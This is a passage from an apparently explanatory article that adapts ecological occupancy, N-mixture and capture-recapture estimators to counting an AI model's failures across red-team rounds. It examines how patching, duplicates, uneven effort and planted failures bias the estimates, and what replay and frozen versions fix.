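C(T, y) is the number of ways to choose y rounds out of T. The sum runs from k = 0 to y, so the analyst does not need the arbitrary upper bound K that causes trouble with counts. But the model has three unknowns, which two rounds cannot determine. Haines found the results for the zero-inflated and negative binomial versions disappointing and recommends against using either without extensive data.

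In this model, ψ is the share of categories that are eligible, meaning they can contain failures. Some eligible categories are empty by chance, so the share of all categories that contain a failure is ψ(1 − e^(−λ)).

| Model | Unknowns | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial occupancy | ψ, q | What share of categories contain a failure, if all faulty categories are equally easy to find? |
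| Royle–Nichols | λ, p | How many failures does an average category contain? |
| Zero-inflated N-mixture | ψ, λ, p | What share of categories can contain failures, and how many does an eligible one contain on average? |

### What patching does to the estimate

In the example with 35 faulty categories, round one finds something in 17.5 on average. If the developer completely clears half of those, 8.75 become clean and about 26 faulty categories remain. Round two then finds something in 4.375 of the categories where round one did, and in 8.75 others. The expected values are now d₂ = 4.375 and d₁ = 21.875, and the formula gives ψ = 1.07.

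A share cannot exceed 1, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 1. The analyst concludes that all 50 categories are faulty, when about 26 are. Allowing a different q in each round lowers the formula's result only to 1.05. The Royle–Nichols model also gives a ψ of 1, and its estimate of the number of failures is infinite.

The error has the same form as the error in the total. If the developer clears a fraction g of the categories found in round one, the formula gives

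estimated ψ = ψ(1 − gq/2)² / (1 − g).

In this example, the estimate reaches its maximum of 50 when g is about 0.45 and stays there as the developer clears more categories.

Patching rarely clears a whole category, though, because testers usually find only some of its failures. The next table again starts with 35 faulty categories and a q of 0.5 in round one, but now every faulty category has the same number of failures, and the developer patches every failure that testers find in round one.

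| Failures in each faulty category | Faulty categories in round two | Estimated faulty categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 50 |
| 4 | 35.0 | 41.1 |
| 8 | 35.0 | 37.5 |

With four failures per category, almost every category is still faulty after patching, but the estimate from the yes-or-no record is 6 too high because patches make a second find in the same category less likely. The error shrinks as the number of failures per category grows, because each patch then removes a smaller share of what testers could find.

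The same happens in the running example, where patching all 60 known failures leaves about 47 of the original 49 faulty categories still faulty. The binomial estimate rises from 46 to 50, while the estimated total number of failures goes from 200 to infinity. But an estimate of 50 out of 50 is little help to the developer in deciding where to look next.

### Turnover that has nothing to do with testing

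Huynh and Hwang studied how occupancy estimates behave when individuals come and go at random. Their Proposition 4 shows that the binomial model underestimates ψ whenever the shared fraction, c, is above 0, by an amount that grows with c. Approximately,

estimated ψ = ψ × q / (q + Δ),

where q is 1 − e^(−λp), the average chance of a find at an eligible site. The term Δ is 0 when c is 0. It increases with c, and it shrinks with more visits or a larger λp.

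This happens because turnover makes the eligible sites more alike. If c is 0, every eligible site gets a fresh set of individuals at each visit, so all eligible sites are equally easy to find in the long run, as the binomial model assumes. If c is high, some sites have many individuals throughout and others have few or none. Surveyors then find the crowded sites repeatedly, which makes the estimate of q too high and the estimate of ψ too low.

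Proposition 5 concerns the zero-inflated N-mixture model, which estimates ψ correctly at c = 1, where closure holds, and at c = 0, where nothing persists. At c = 0, the estimated λ is again infinite. Under the fitted model, every eligible site then has a vast number of individuals, each almost impossible to detect, so all eligible sites are equally easy to find. This is in effect the binomial model, which is correct at c = 0.

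Between these extremes, the error can go either way. In simulations with a true ψ of 0.7, Huynh and Hwang compared the two models:

| Model | Average number per eligible site | c | Error in ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 1 | 1 | Up to 35% too low |
| Zero-inflated N-mixture | 1 | 0.25 | About 28% to 40% too high |
| Zero-inflated N-mixture | 1 | 0.75 | Slightly too low |
| Zero-inflated N-mixture | 2 | 0.5 | About 10% to 13% too high |

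The zero-inflated N-mixture model often estimated ψ as exactly 1 when there were seven or more visits, p = 0.5, an average of one individual and c = 0.25. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 99% of the time in some settings and never in others.

These results do not apply to patching. In Huynh and Hwang's model, new individuals replace those that leave, and eligible sites remain eligible. At worst, finds on successive visits to the same eligible site are independent. Patching makes finds in successive rounds negatively related, because it removes failures where testers found them. In the half-cleared example, testers in round two find failures in 25% of the categories where round one found them, but in 50% of the faulty categories where round one found none. The binomial estimate is therefore too high, the opposite of the error in Proposition 4.

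### Present now or present at some time

Proposition 4 also seems to contradict ecologists' field studies of closure. *Occupancy estimation and the closure assumption* (Rota, Fletcher and colleagues, 2009) reports that sites can gain or lose a species during a typical occupancy study, and that such changes usually lead to overestimates of occupancy. Huynh and Hwang cite work by Kendall and by Otto and their colleagues for the point that closure often fails even within a single season.

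Most of the disagreement comes from the definition of occupancy. In the simulations with an average of one individual, 37% of the eligible sites are empty at any moment, so the share of all sites with an individual present is 0.7 × 0.63, or 0.44. At c = 1, the binomial estimate is about 35% below 0.7, or near 0.46. This is close to the share of sites with an individual present but well below the share that are eligible, which is 0.7. At c = 0, the estimate rises to 0.7, although still only 44% of sites are occupied on any one visit. As turnover increases, the estimate shifts from the share of sites occupied now to the share occupied at some time.

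Updates that clear categories at random have a similar effect. Suppose an update clears 8.75 of the 35 faulty categories, regardless of what testers found. If the analyst allows a different q in each round, the estimate is 35, which is both the number faulty at the start and the number ever faulty, but only about 26 are faulty in the new version. If the update also makes 8.75 clean categories faulty, 35 are faulty afterwards and about 44 have ever been faulty, but the estimate is 47. When updates both clear categories and make others faulty, ψ can exceed even the share ever faulty.

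Over a long study, an occupancy model can count a brief visit as occupation. *Exploiting opportunistic observations to estimate changes in seasonal site use* gives the example of the hen harrier. Local ornithologists knew that the bird had not tried to breed in any of nine wetlands, but an annual occupancy model can treat a single sighting of a passing bird as evidence that the species occupied the site. Likewise, a failure that appeared for a week in one experimental version of an AI model could lead a red team to count its category as faulty for the whole campaign.

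The timing of the visits affects which quantity the model estimates. Valente, Jirinec and Leu (2024), in *Thinking beyond the closure assumption*, tracked 41 male wood thrushes, built a simulation from their movements and sampled the simulated birds with 162 survey protocols. The average occupancy estimate ranged from 0.18 to 0.80 across protocols. Short surveys close together gave good estimates of the share of sites occupied at one instant. Longer surveys further apart gave unbiased estimates of the share occupied during a day, but underestimated the share occupied during the season. For occupancy at one instant, a simple regression that did not correct for missed birds did better than the occupancy models.

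The range from 0.18 to 0.80 also includes the effect of the survey radius, which has no clear counterpart in red teaming. But the timing advice still applies, so a team that wants to know about the current version should run its rounds close together, before anything changes. An analyst may be unable to correct for the timing afterwards. Parvin, Jirinec and colleagues (2026), in *Survey protocols drive heterogeneity in occupancy estimates that cannot be standardized*, recommend four consecutive surveys of 15 to 20 minutes for wood thrushes, which an observer can complete in one visit.

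Another remedy is to model the changes. Kendall, Hines and colleagues (2013), in *Relaxing the closure assumption in single-season occupancy models*, let a species arrive at each site late and leave early. In their simulations, this eliminated the bias in occupancy, and the data usually revealed the violation of closure if detection was reasonably good. They applied the model to four amphibians in Maryland and found that two toad species reached their breeding sites later than a frog and a salamander, and left earlier. Unlike the toads, an AI model's failures may disappear because someone found them and developers fixed them.

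### Occupancy is steadier than abundance

Models that give very different estimates of abundance often give similar estimates of occupancy. Huynh and Hwang fitted several models to a survey of the fisher, a carnivorous mammal of North American forests. Surveyors checked 464 sites in California eight times each and detected fishers at 64 of them, or 13.8%.

| Model | ψ | Fishers per eligible site, λ | p | Fishers at all 464 sites |
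|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 0.140 | 0.51 | Set to 1 | 33 |
| Royle–Nichols | 0.150 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 74 |
| Zero-inflated N-mixture | 0.175 | 1.79 | 0.22 | 145 |

The last column multiplies the number of eligible sites by λ. All 464 sites are eligible in the Royle–Nichols model, which is why its λ is so low. The total varies more than fourfold, but ψ stays between 0.14 and 0.18. A combined model that also estimates c gives 0.154. The models agree even more closely on the share of sites that contain a fisher, because 0.175 × (1 − e^(−1.79)) is 0.146.

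The two models' estimates of λ, 0.51 and 1.79, differ partly because of a convention. The binomial model cannot separate λ from p, so analysts often set p to 1, and the 0.51 is then an estimate of λp. In the zero-inflated N-mixture model, λp is 1.79 × 0.22, or 0.39, which is much closer to 0.51 than 1.79 is.

The agreement on occupancy is not very impressive, because there was little left to estimate. According to the binomial model, each visit had about a 40% chance of detecting fishers at an occupied site, so eight visits would miss fewer than 2% of the occupied sites. Two rounds with a q of 0.5 would miss a quarter of the faulty categories, and the models' estimates of that number then differ, as with the estimates of 35 and 40.

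Huynh and Hwang also analysed five bird species at 50 locations, as many as the running example has categories, with 11 visits to each. For the blue jay, the zero-inflated N-mixture model estimated 49 birds per eligible location, with a standard error of 428, yet its ψ was 0.729, almost the same as the binomial model's 0.723. For the catbird, the two values of ψ were 0.740 and 0.403. The zero-inflated N-mixture model estimated λ as 0.85, so the share of locations that contained a catbird was 0.740 × (1 − e^(−0.85)), or 0.42, which is close to the binomial model's 0.403. A red team that compares these models should therefore compare the share of categories that contain a failure, not ψ.

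## Whether the data can reveal a wrong estimate

An analyst with only the table of counts usually cannot tell that the model changed between rounds. With two rounds and a Poisson number of failures per category, detecting the change is impossible even in principle.

### Different histories, identical counts

In the running example, round one finds 60 of 200 failures and patches remove 48 of those, leaving 152. An unchanged model with 760 failures would produce counts with the same means and covariance if round one found each failure with probability 0.079 and round two with probability 0.060. The two means and the covariance determine the distribution of the counts, so no test of fit can distinguish the two cases, however many categories the table has.

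With three rounds, it is just barely possible to distinguish a changing set of failures from a fixed one. Suppose 140 failures are present in all three rounds, and each round also has 60 of its own. An analyst who assumes closure can match all the means and covariances with 286 failures and a detection probability of 0.21. The two explanations differ in the average number of failures that all three rounds find, which is actually 3.8 but would be 2.6 under closure. A team can estimate this number from the counts only by using three-way products of their deviations from the mean. With 50 categories, the standard error of that estimate is more than 10 failures. The team would need more than 10,000 categories to see the difference clearly.

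### Small violations and large errors

In *On the robustness of N‐mixture models*, Link, Schofield and colleagues used simulated surveys to test how visible such errors are. Each survey had 50 sites with an average of 100 animals per site, a detection probability of 0.42 and three or six visits. They generated 1,000 data sets for each setting and broke one assumption at a time.

In one simulation, half of the variation in abundance occurred between visits, although the closure assumption is that abundance doesn't change between visits. With three visits, the mean estimate was about 235 animals per site. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the data look like what the fitted model would produce. Even after calibration, the test rejected the model only 16% of the time, so an analyst would usually have accepted the model with an estimate more than twice the true abundance.

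If abundance varies like a Poisson variable, this simulation corresponds to a shared fraction of 0.5, and the λ/c formula gives 200. Chance probably explains most of the gap between 200 and 235. The estimate divides by a noisy covariance, so underestimating the covariance raises the result more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

The red-team equivalent is an update that replaces half of the failures, which would raise the expected estimate in the running example from 200 to 400. Patching 80% of the found failures distorts the estimate more, although it removes only 24% of all failures.

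In another simulation, observers counted 2% of the animals twice, which raised the estimates by 18% to 21%. A red team makes the same mistake when two reports of one failure both stay in a round's count. Dividing the covariance by the mean count is one way to calculate p. Duplicates have a different effect on another, which uses the variation within categories:

p = 1 − (average variance within a category / mean count)

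On a frozen version with a clean log, both formulas give 0.3 in the running example. If testers log a random 2% of their findings twice, the covariance formula still leads to a total of 200, but the variance formula leads to 229. At 10%, the totals are 200 and 445. Maximum likelihood uses both kinds of information, so duplicates can inflate its estimate too.

Link and colleagues also let the detection probability vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, so that it mostly stayed between 0.38 and 0.46. This variation raised the estimates by 19% to 21%. The equivalent for a red team is uneven effort, such as a tester spending longer on Portuguese in one round and on Polish in the next.

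Uneven effort matters more in categories with more failures. At a site with 100 animals, a change of 0.02 in p moves the expected count by 2, which is noticeable next to random variation of about 5. In a category with four failures, the same change moves the expected count by 0.08, and random variation is about 0.9. In the running example, the standard deviation of p would have to be about 0.06 for the variance formula to give a total 20% too high, and effort would have to vary by roughly a quarter to cause that. An automated campaign with a hundred failures in each category would be as sensitive to uneven effort as the simulated surveys.

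Link and colleagues conclude that goodness-of-fit tests are unlikely to detect violations of this size. Many red teams would struggle to keep duplicates below 2% or to hold effort constant to within a few percent, and they could not tell from the counts when they had failed.

### Counts without a population

Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data*, trace the problem to the animals being unmarked. They argue that counts lose most of the information about N because they don't show which finds are repeats.

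A model with no parameter for the number of failures, N, can describe the counts about as well as one that includes it. A simple example gives each category a fixed rate of reports and treats each round's count as a Poisson draw at that rate. If the rates have a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.36, the mean count and the covariance between rounds are the same as in the running example. The average variance within a category is 1.2 instead of 0.84, but with 50 categories and two rounds this difference is less than two standard errors.

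To compare models, Barker and colleagues used AIC:

AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

A lower score is better, and a difference of one point is too small to favour either model. The model without N scored better than the other model, or within one point of it, in 82% of data sets when counts were lowest. This share fell to 59% and then 41% as counts grew. Larger counts therefore make the two models easier to tell apart, but they also make the estimate more sensitive to uneven detection.

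This also explains some of the infinite estimates. As λ goes to infinity and p goes to zero, the negative binomial N-mixture model approaches the model with a fixed rate for each category. When the N-mixture estimate is infinite, as it was for the tortoises, the best fit is this fixed-rate model, which does not include a population size.

Barker and colleagues advise ecologists to report relative abundance, meaning how sites or periods compare, unless they collect extra data that help to estimate p. Ordinary Poisson regression can estimate relative abundance and adjust for known influences on detection. Link and colleagues also recommend collecting extra data, such as recaptures of marked individuals. A red team's record of known failures is a similar kind of data.

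Simulations support the advice on relative abundance. Kéry and Royle (2016), in *Binomial N-Mixture Models*, simulated three visits to each of 267 sites and broke six assumptions in turn. In the simulation without closure, each visit's population was a random number centred on the previous visit's population. The estimated mean was 9.03 animals per site when the true mean was 2.71, and 95% of the estimates fell between 3.34 and 16.80, so almost all were too high. But the estimated effect of a site's features on abundance averaged between 0.99 and 1.02 under all six violations, close to the true value of 1.

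A red team might therefore be able to show that its model has twice as many failures in Portuguese as in English without knowing either number. This requires testers who are equally good in both languages and updates that affect both equally. If the developer patches Portuguese first, the comparison is biased too.

### Where the estimates have held up

Some ecologists are more optimistic. Kéry (2018), in *Identifiability in N-mixture models*, screened a large collection of bird data and found that the data sets were mostly sufficient to estimate the models' parameters. The negative binomial caused the most trouble. He recommends N-mixture models as long as their estimates stop changing as the analyst raises the bound K.

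His result answers the objection that the estimates are often arbitrary, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. In the patched example, a table with enough categories would give a stable but wrong estimate near 760.

Better evidence for the models comes from a population whose true size was known. *N-mixture models estimate abundance reliably* (Neubauer, Wolska and colleagues, 2021) uses 33 years of data on marsh tits, small woodland birds, from four plots in Białowieża Forest in Poland. Observers counted singing males six times each spring. In a separate study, researchers visited each plot 15 to 25 times a year to map territories and find nest holes, and they put coloured rings on most of the breeding adults. Treating each plot in each year as a separate site gave 132 comparisons.

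The highest of the six counts matched the true number of pairs in only 9 of the 132 cases, so the raw counts were nearly always too low. The model's 95% intervals contained the true number in 116 cases, or 88%. The intervals that missed were too high about as often as they were too low. When the researchers allowed for pairs whose territories lay partly outside a plot, only seven intervals missed, all of them too low.

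The estimates were less accurate at the extremes. With two pairs on a plot, the model estimated 1.49 times the true number on average, and with nine pairs it estimated 0.80 times. The best-fitting model used the same average density for every plot and year, which pulls individual estimates towards that average. Neubauer and colleagues also found this pattern in simulations where every assumption about detection held. A red team can expect something similar, with estimates that are too low for the AI model's worst categories.

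The counts violated the assumption that each bird is detected independently. A male marsh tit often sings in reply to a neighbour, so hearing one makes it easier to hear another. Red-team results can violate the assumption in a similar way, because a tester who finds one failure may look for others like it. The researchers recorded these song exchanges and let detection probability depend on their number. In the first survey of spring, the estimated detection probability was 0.45 with no exchanges and 0.67 with two, but the adjustment barely changed the abundance estimates.

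Marsh tits also satisfy closure unusually well. They form permanent pairs and defend territories of about five hectares, and their nests rarely fail before the eggs hatch. Some birds may still have died, left or passed through during the two months of counts. Hearing a marsh tit does not remove it from the wood, but a failure that a red team reports is more likely than an unreported one to be gone by the next round. The marsh tit study therefore supports using the method on a frozen version but provides little evidence for using it on a model that someone patches between rounds.

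### What each check can catch

Some violations of closure leave traces that an analyst can look for with the checks below. Passing every check does not establish closure, because a changed model can produce the same counts as an unchanged one.

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance for each pair of rounds | Gradual turnover, infinite estimates | Patching after every round |
| Trend in the mean count | A steady loss of failures, or steadily weaker testing | Replacement that keeps the total constant |
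| Parametric bootstrap | Duplicates, very unequal categories | Most violations when p is low and categories are few |
| Quasi-coefficient of variation | Uneven detection | Duplicates |
| Other abundance distributions | A total that depends on the choice of distribution | Any change for which every distribution gives a similar wrong total |

If the model doesn't change and each round uses equal effort, every pair of rounds has the same expected covariance. If each update replaces 30% of the failures, the covariance in the running example is 0.252 for neighbouring rounds and 0.086 for rounds one and five. With 50 categories, this difference is smaller than its standard error, so comparing the covariances is useful only with several hundred categories.

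Repeated patching does not produce the same decline. If the developer fixes 80% of the found failures after every round, the covariance is 0.072 between rounds one and two and 0.055 between rounds one and three. Both are so low that the pattern looks like that of a frozen version with a low detection probability. The covariances are still worth calculating, because Dennis and colleagues showed that a zero or negative average indicates that the Poisson estimate is infinite.

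The mean count is more informative about patching, provided there are enough rounds. One set of patches lowers the expected count from 60 to 46, a drop of only about 1.5 standard errors. After four sets at the same repair rate, the five counts would be about 60, 46, 35, 26 and 20, a decline too large to attribute to chance.

Poisson regression can formally test for a steady rise or fall in abundance or detection. Duarte, Adams and Peterson (2018), in *Fitting N-mixture models to count data with unmodeled heterogeneity*, found that it can diagnose the risk of bias from these trends. They simulated 837 combinations of detection probability, number of sites, number of visits, and the type and amount of extra variation. The Poisson N-mixture model did well when its assumptions held and detection probability was at least 0.3, but even slight unmodelled variation caused substantial bias.

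A parametric bootstrap tests the overall fit. The analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many new tables, and refits it to each one. A statistic such as chi-square measures how far each table is from its fitted model. If the real table is further away than almost all the simulated ones, the model fits badly. Kéry and Royle suggest at least 1,000 simulated tables and found that the test was reasonably sensitive to most of the violations they tried. Those were all unmodelled differences in abundance or detection, and they did not try lack of closure. Duarte and colleagues found that the test was a poor guide to bias when detection and sample sizes were low, as they probably are in many red-team campaigns.

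The size of the misfit is no better a guide. The ratio ĉ compares the variation in the data with the variation the fitted model predicts, and it should be about 1 if the model is right. In simulations by Knape and colleagues where detection varied, ĉ was only about 1.5 when the estimated abundance was twice the true value. Analysts often respond to moderate misfit by multiplying the variances of the estimates by ĉ. When ĉ is 1.5, this widens the intervals by 22% but leaves the estimate at twice the true value.

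Duarte and colleagues introduced the quasi-coefficient of variation, a measure of variability that an analyst calculates from the counts before fitting a model, and found it useful for diagnosing potential bias. A master's thesis, *Diagnosing model deviations in the N-Mixture models* (2019), found that it responded to unmodelled variation in detection but not to double counts, while measures of overdispersion such as ĉ responded to both. It makes sense to calculate the quasi-coefficient of variation and a measure of overdispersion.

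A similar check on yes-or-no records takes many rounds. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* found signs of uneven detection in 93% of simulated data sets in which every site was occupied and visited 20 times. Uneven detection was harder to diagnose with fewer visits or fewer occupied sites.

Refitting the counts with Poisson, zero-inflated Poisson and negative binomial distributions shows how much the estimated total depends on the choice of distribution. The distribution that fits best does not always give the most accurate estimate. When Knape and colleagues simulated Poisson abundance with uneven detection, AIC could not distinguish the negative binomial model from the true one, although the negative binomial greatly overestimated abundance.

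Knape and colleagues had the same difficulty with real counts of northern shoveler ducks at 50 Swedish wetlands. Observers had visited most of the wetlands ten times in three weeks, which is more rounds than most red teams could manage. By one measure, ĉ was 11.0 for the Poisson model and 4.4 for the zero-inflated Poisson, so both fitted badly. It was 0.9 for the negative binomial, which seemed to fit well, but that model's estimate kept growing as they raised K. Allowing for uneven detection did not solve the problem, and they found no N-mixture model that both fitted the counts adequately and gave a reasonable estimate.

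## Freezing the model and tracking each failure

A red team can prevent most of these errors when it plans the campaign. If it runs several rounds on one frozen version, the set of failures stays the same between rounds, so the closure assumption holds. If it also records which failures each round found, it can identify repeats, which a table of counts doesn't show, and correct the estimate when the model does change.

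### Several rounds on each version

Ecologists who follow a population for years often use the robust design, which Kenneth Pollock proposed in 1982. They take several samples close together in a short burst, then leave a long gap before the next burst. The population may change during the gaps, but *Robust Design*, a set of notes for a wildlife course, lists the assumption that the population gains and loses no animals within a burst. In *The Robust Design*, a lab exercise from the same course, students work with five bursts of three samples each. They use a closed model to estimate the population in each burst, and a model that allows change to estimate survival between bursts. According to *The robust design for capture-recapture studies* (2001), the extra samples give more information about detection, which makes the estimates less biased and more precise.

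For a red team, each burst is a set of rounds on one frozen version. Three rounds on the invented model, with its 200 failures and detection probability of 0.3, would find about 131 of them. If the developer then repairs 80% of those, 95 failures remain in the next version, and three more rounds would find about 62. An analyst who estimates each version's total only from that version's rounds would expect to get 200 for the first and 95 for the second. The patches cause no bias, because they never come between two rounds in the same analysis.

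Freezing a model is easier than keeping the bird population of a wood fixed, because a developer can copy the model. Several teams can attack identical copies in the same week while the developer patches the version that customers use. However, the testers then spend more time on a version that will soon be out of date.

Even in a frozen version, some failures may come and go between rounds, such as those close to the rerun threshold. They resemble the short-term wanderers in Pollock's (1981) *Capture-Recapture Models*, which describes populations that combine wanderers with permanent residents. Huynh and Hwang later made a similar split between shared and round-specific individuals.

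### Two lists of failures

Suppose two teams attack a frozen version without seeing each other's results. Each finds 60 failures, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team therefore found 18 of the first team's 60, or 30%. If it found the same share of all failures, its own 60 are 30% of the total, which must be 200. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of failures on both. In a column on measuring software security, Geer (2015) borrowed the formula from the study of frogs in ponds to help answer whether patching vulnerabilities matters.

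Because m is in the denominator, an unusually small overlap raises the estimate more than an unusually large one lowers it. Over many campaigns like this one, the estimates would average about 205. Chapman's correction removes almost all of this bias and stays finite when the lists have nothing in common:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

With 60 failures found in each round and 18 found in both, the estimate is about 195. Over many campaigns it would average very close to 200, because the overlap is sometimes smaller than 18, which raises the estimate. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 30. With only the counts from two rounds, an error of one standard error in the covariance could put the total anywhere from 129 to 440.

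The two-list estimator does not use the grid of categories, so failures don't have to follow a Poisson distribution and can cluster in a few languages. When the categories were fairly unequal, the Poisson formula for counts gave a total of 67, but the two lists would still give 200. The teams can also differ in skill. If the second team found half of all failures, its list would have 100 failures, 30 of them shared, and the estimate would again be 60 × 100/30 = 200. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (2001), El Emam and Laitenberger simulated code inspections and recommended an estimator that allows inspectors to differ in ability.

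But the analyst has to match the records correctly. If the analyst misses six of the 18 repeats because the teams worded their prompts differently, the estimate rises to 300. False alarms also raise the estimate when they differ between teams. Ten such false alarms on each list would make it 70 × 70/18, or about 272.

False alarms can recur, so two lists can agree on a failure that isn't real. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had five configurations of Claude scan small JavaScript applications five times each. In one application, all 25 scans reported a nonexistent database vulnerability in a function that only printed the query and returned an empty list.

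### A patch between the two lists

Tracking individual failures does not by itself fix a violation of closure. Suppose the developer repairs 80% of the first team's failures before the second team starts. The new version has 152 failures, 12 of them on the first team's list. The second team finds 45.6 on average, including 3.6 of those 12, and the formula gives 60 × 45.6/3.6 = 760. The analysis of counts gave the same answer when each round had its own detection probability, for the same reason.

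The team can correct this by replaying all 60 recorded failures on the new version and finding that 12 still occur. The second team found 3.6 of those 12, so its detection probability was 0.3, and the new version contains 45.6/0.3 = 152 failures. In symbols:

N₂ = n₂ × M / m

M is the number of known failures that are still present, which is 12 here instead of 60.

The correction also works for changes other than patching. Suppose fine-tuning replaces 30% of the failures with new ones, and 42 of the 60 known failures survive. If the second team finds 60 failures, including an expected 12.6 of those 42, the estimate is 60 × 42/12.6 = 200, which is the true number. This requires the new failures to be as easy to find, on average, as the surviving known ones. The second team must also search without seeing the first list, and its count must exclude the replay results.

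Replay needs several runs per prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt with no observed failures can still have a positive chance of failing, and proposes using early results to choose which of these prompts to run again. If the team replays each prompt only once and surviving failures recur 80% of the time, it will find on average 9.6 of the 12 surviving failures. Dividing the full overlap of 3.6 by 9.6 gives a detection probability of 0.375 and an estimated total of 122, which is too low. The team can avoid this error by counting the overlap only among failures that it reproduced in the replay. A patch may also block the recorded wording without fixing the failure, so replay should include paraphrases.

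### How uncertain a small overlap is

The corrected estimate is right on average, but it depends on how many of just 12 failures the second team happens to find. The table assumes that the team also finds 42 failures not on the first list.

| Known failures found again, of 12 | Probability | Estimated total | With Chapman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Infinite | 558 |
| 1 | 7% | 516 | 285 |
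| 2 | 17% | 264 | 194 |
| 3 | 24% | 180 | 149 |
| 4 | 23% | 138 | 121 |
| 5 | 16% | 113 | 103 |
| 6 | 8% | 96 | 90 |

The true total is 152. Finding one more or one fewer of the known failures can change the estimate by dozens, and a team would not know whether its estimate happened to be close. The estimate becomes less reliable as the developer repairs more of the known failures. If the developer repairs all of them, M is zero and the formula cannot give a meaningful estimate.

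Having a second independent team test the patched version would help much more than further analysis. Each team would find about 46 of the 152 failures, with about 14 in common, and the standard error of the estimate would be roughly 26. This is the robust design again, and it does not depend on replay.

### When ecologists cannot replay

The replay formula is a version of the Jolly–Seber estimator, which George Jolly and George Seber published separately in 1965 for populations that gain and lose animals. Ecologists cannot summon every marked animal to see which are still alive, so they infer M from later catches. They look at two groups of marked animals that are alive at the second visit: the R that they catch and release then, and those that they miss. If r of the first group and z of the second turn up later, and both groups are equally likely to do so, then:

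M = m + R × z / r

Patching can break this assumption. Suppose the developer repairs 80% of the failures found in the second round, including the survivors found again, but doesn't return to the known failures that round missed. A third round then finds about 2.7 of the second round's 45.6 failures, and 2.5 of the 8.4 known survivors that the second round missed. The formula gives an M of 45.6 instead of 12, and the estimated total for the second version is 578 instead of 152. If the developer instead tries again to repair all known failures, with the same success rate for each, the formula gives the correct M. A red team that can replay its failures can count M directly instead of using the formula.

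Replay measures the survival rate only of failures that somebody has found. In the example, 12 of the 60 known failures (20%) survive the patches, as do all 140 unknown ones. An analyst who applied the 20% rate to all 200 failures would conclude that the patches had removed 160, when they removed only 48.

### Keeping some failures from the developer

To learn how patches affect unreported failures, the team can withhold a random subset of its findings from the developer. Suppose it reports 40 of the 60 and withholds the other 20. The developer repairs 32 of the 40, and the patches also remove a fifth of the failures they were not aimed at. When the team replays all 60, 8 of the reported failures and 16 of the withheld ones still occur.

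Judging by the withheld failures, 80% of untargeted failures survived. That leaves 112 of the 140 that the first round missed, and adding the 24 known survivors gives a total of 136. Any error in the estimate of the first version's total carries over into this figure. As a separate check, the second team finds about 41 failures, including 7.2 of the 24 known survivors, which again gives a detection probability of 0.3 and a total of 136. Withholding also ensures that there are known failures for the second team to find again, even if the developer repairs everything on the list it receives.

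Twenty withheld failures are a small sample, though. If 16 survive the patch, a 95% interval for the survival rate runs from 58% to 92%, so about 80 to 130 of the 140 unknown failures remain. The 20 may also be unrepresentative. Testers found them, so they are probably easier to find than the other 140, and they may resemble the reported failures more closely. The patch would then remove withheld failures more often than unknown ones, and the estimate of how many unknown failures remain would be too low.

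A developer might reasonably refuse to leave serious failures unrepaired to get a measurement. It can instead run the experiment on a copy trained to fix only the 40, then train the release version to fix all 60. The estimate would describe the copy, but the evidence on how well patches generalise should also apply to the release version if both are trained with the same method. Withholding only minor failures is safer but provides little evidence about serious ones.

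### Planting failures on purpose

Another way to measure the detection probability is to add failures whose locations the organisers know. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software in the early 1970s, under the name error seeding. If testers find s of S planted errors and n natural ones, the estimated number of natural errors is:

N = n × S / s

For example, the organisers fine-tune the model to misbehave in 40 specific ways and confirm by replay that it does. Testers find 12 of the 40 planted failures and 60 others, so the estimated total of unplanted failures is 60 × 40/12 = 200. This needs only one round, so the model can't change between rounds.

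The method requires planted failures to be as hard to find as natural ones. If testers find half of the planted failures but still only 30% of the natural ones, the estimate drops to 120. This error is likely because people can only plant the kinds of failure they know about. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), for instance, has a language model find suitable places in clean code and insert vulnerabilities from a published list of the 25 most dangerous types of weakness. Testers are likely to look for the same types.

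DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for autonomous security systems, shows how large the difference may be. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports that the systems found most of the planted bugs and 18 real vulnerabilities in open-source software. If they were equally good at finding both kinds, there could be fewer than 36 real vulnerabilities in all the code they searched. That is hard to believe, because a single later search of Firefox found 271. Planted bugs in a contest have to be solvable, so they are probably much easier to find than the average real one.

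Planting failures can also change the detection probability it is meant to measure. In *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues tested language models on 20,000 files and found that the share of vulnerabilities they detected fell sharply as the number per file grew. If planted failures distract testers from natural ones in the same way, both kinds become harder to find. The formula may still work for the altered model, but the detection probability will be too low for the original one. Fine-tuning a model to misbehave could also create failures that nobody planted.

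### Testers who miss the same failures

Software engineers have applied capture-recapture to lists of defects since at least 1992, when Eick, Votta, Vander Wiel and colleagues published *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*. Reviewers examined a design separately, and the overlap between their lists gave an estimate of the faults they had all missed. In *Assessing Software Designs Using Capture-Recapture Methods* (1993), Vander Wiel and Votta simulated violations of the method's assumptions. Maximum likelihood estimates could be poor when some faults were harder to find than others, but were satisfactory when the analyst grouped faults of similar difficulty into a few classes. According to Theodoro, the method fails in this literature when reviewers are not independent of each other.

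Two teams' findings can be dependent even if the teams never communicate. In the earlier mixture, half of the 200 failures have a 0.5 chance of discovery and half have a 0.1 chance. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the two-list estimate is 138, the same as for counts. Replay does not remove this bias. If the developer repairs 80% of the found failures, 152 remain, but the corrected estimate is about 90.

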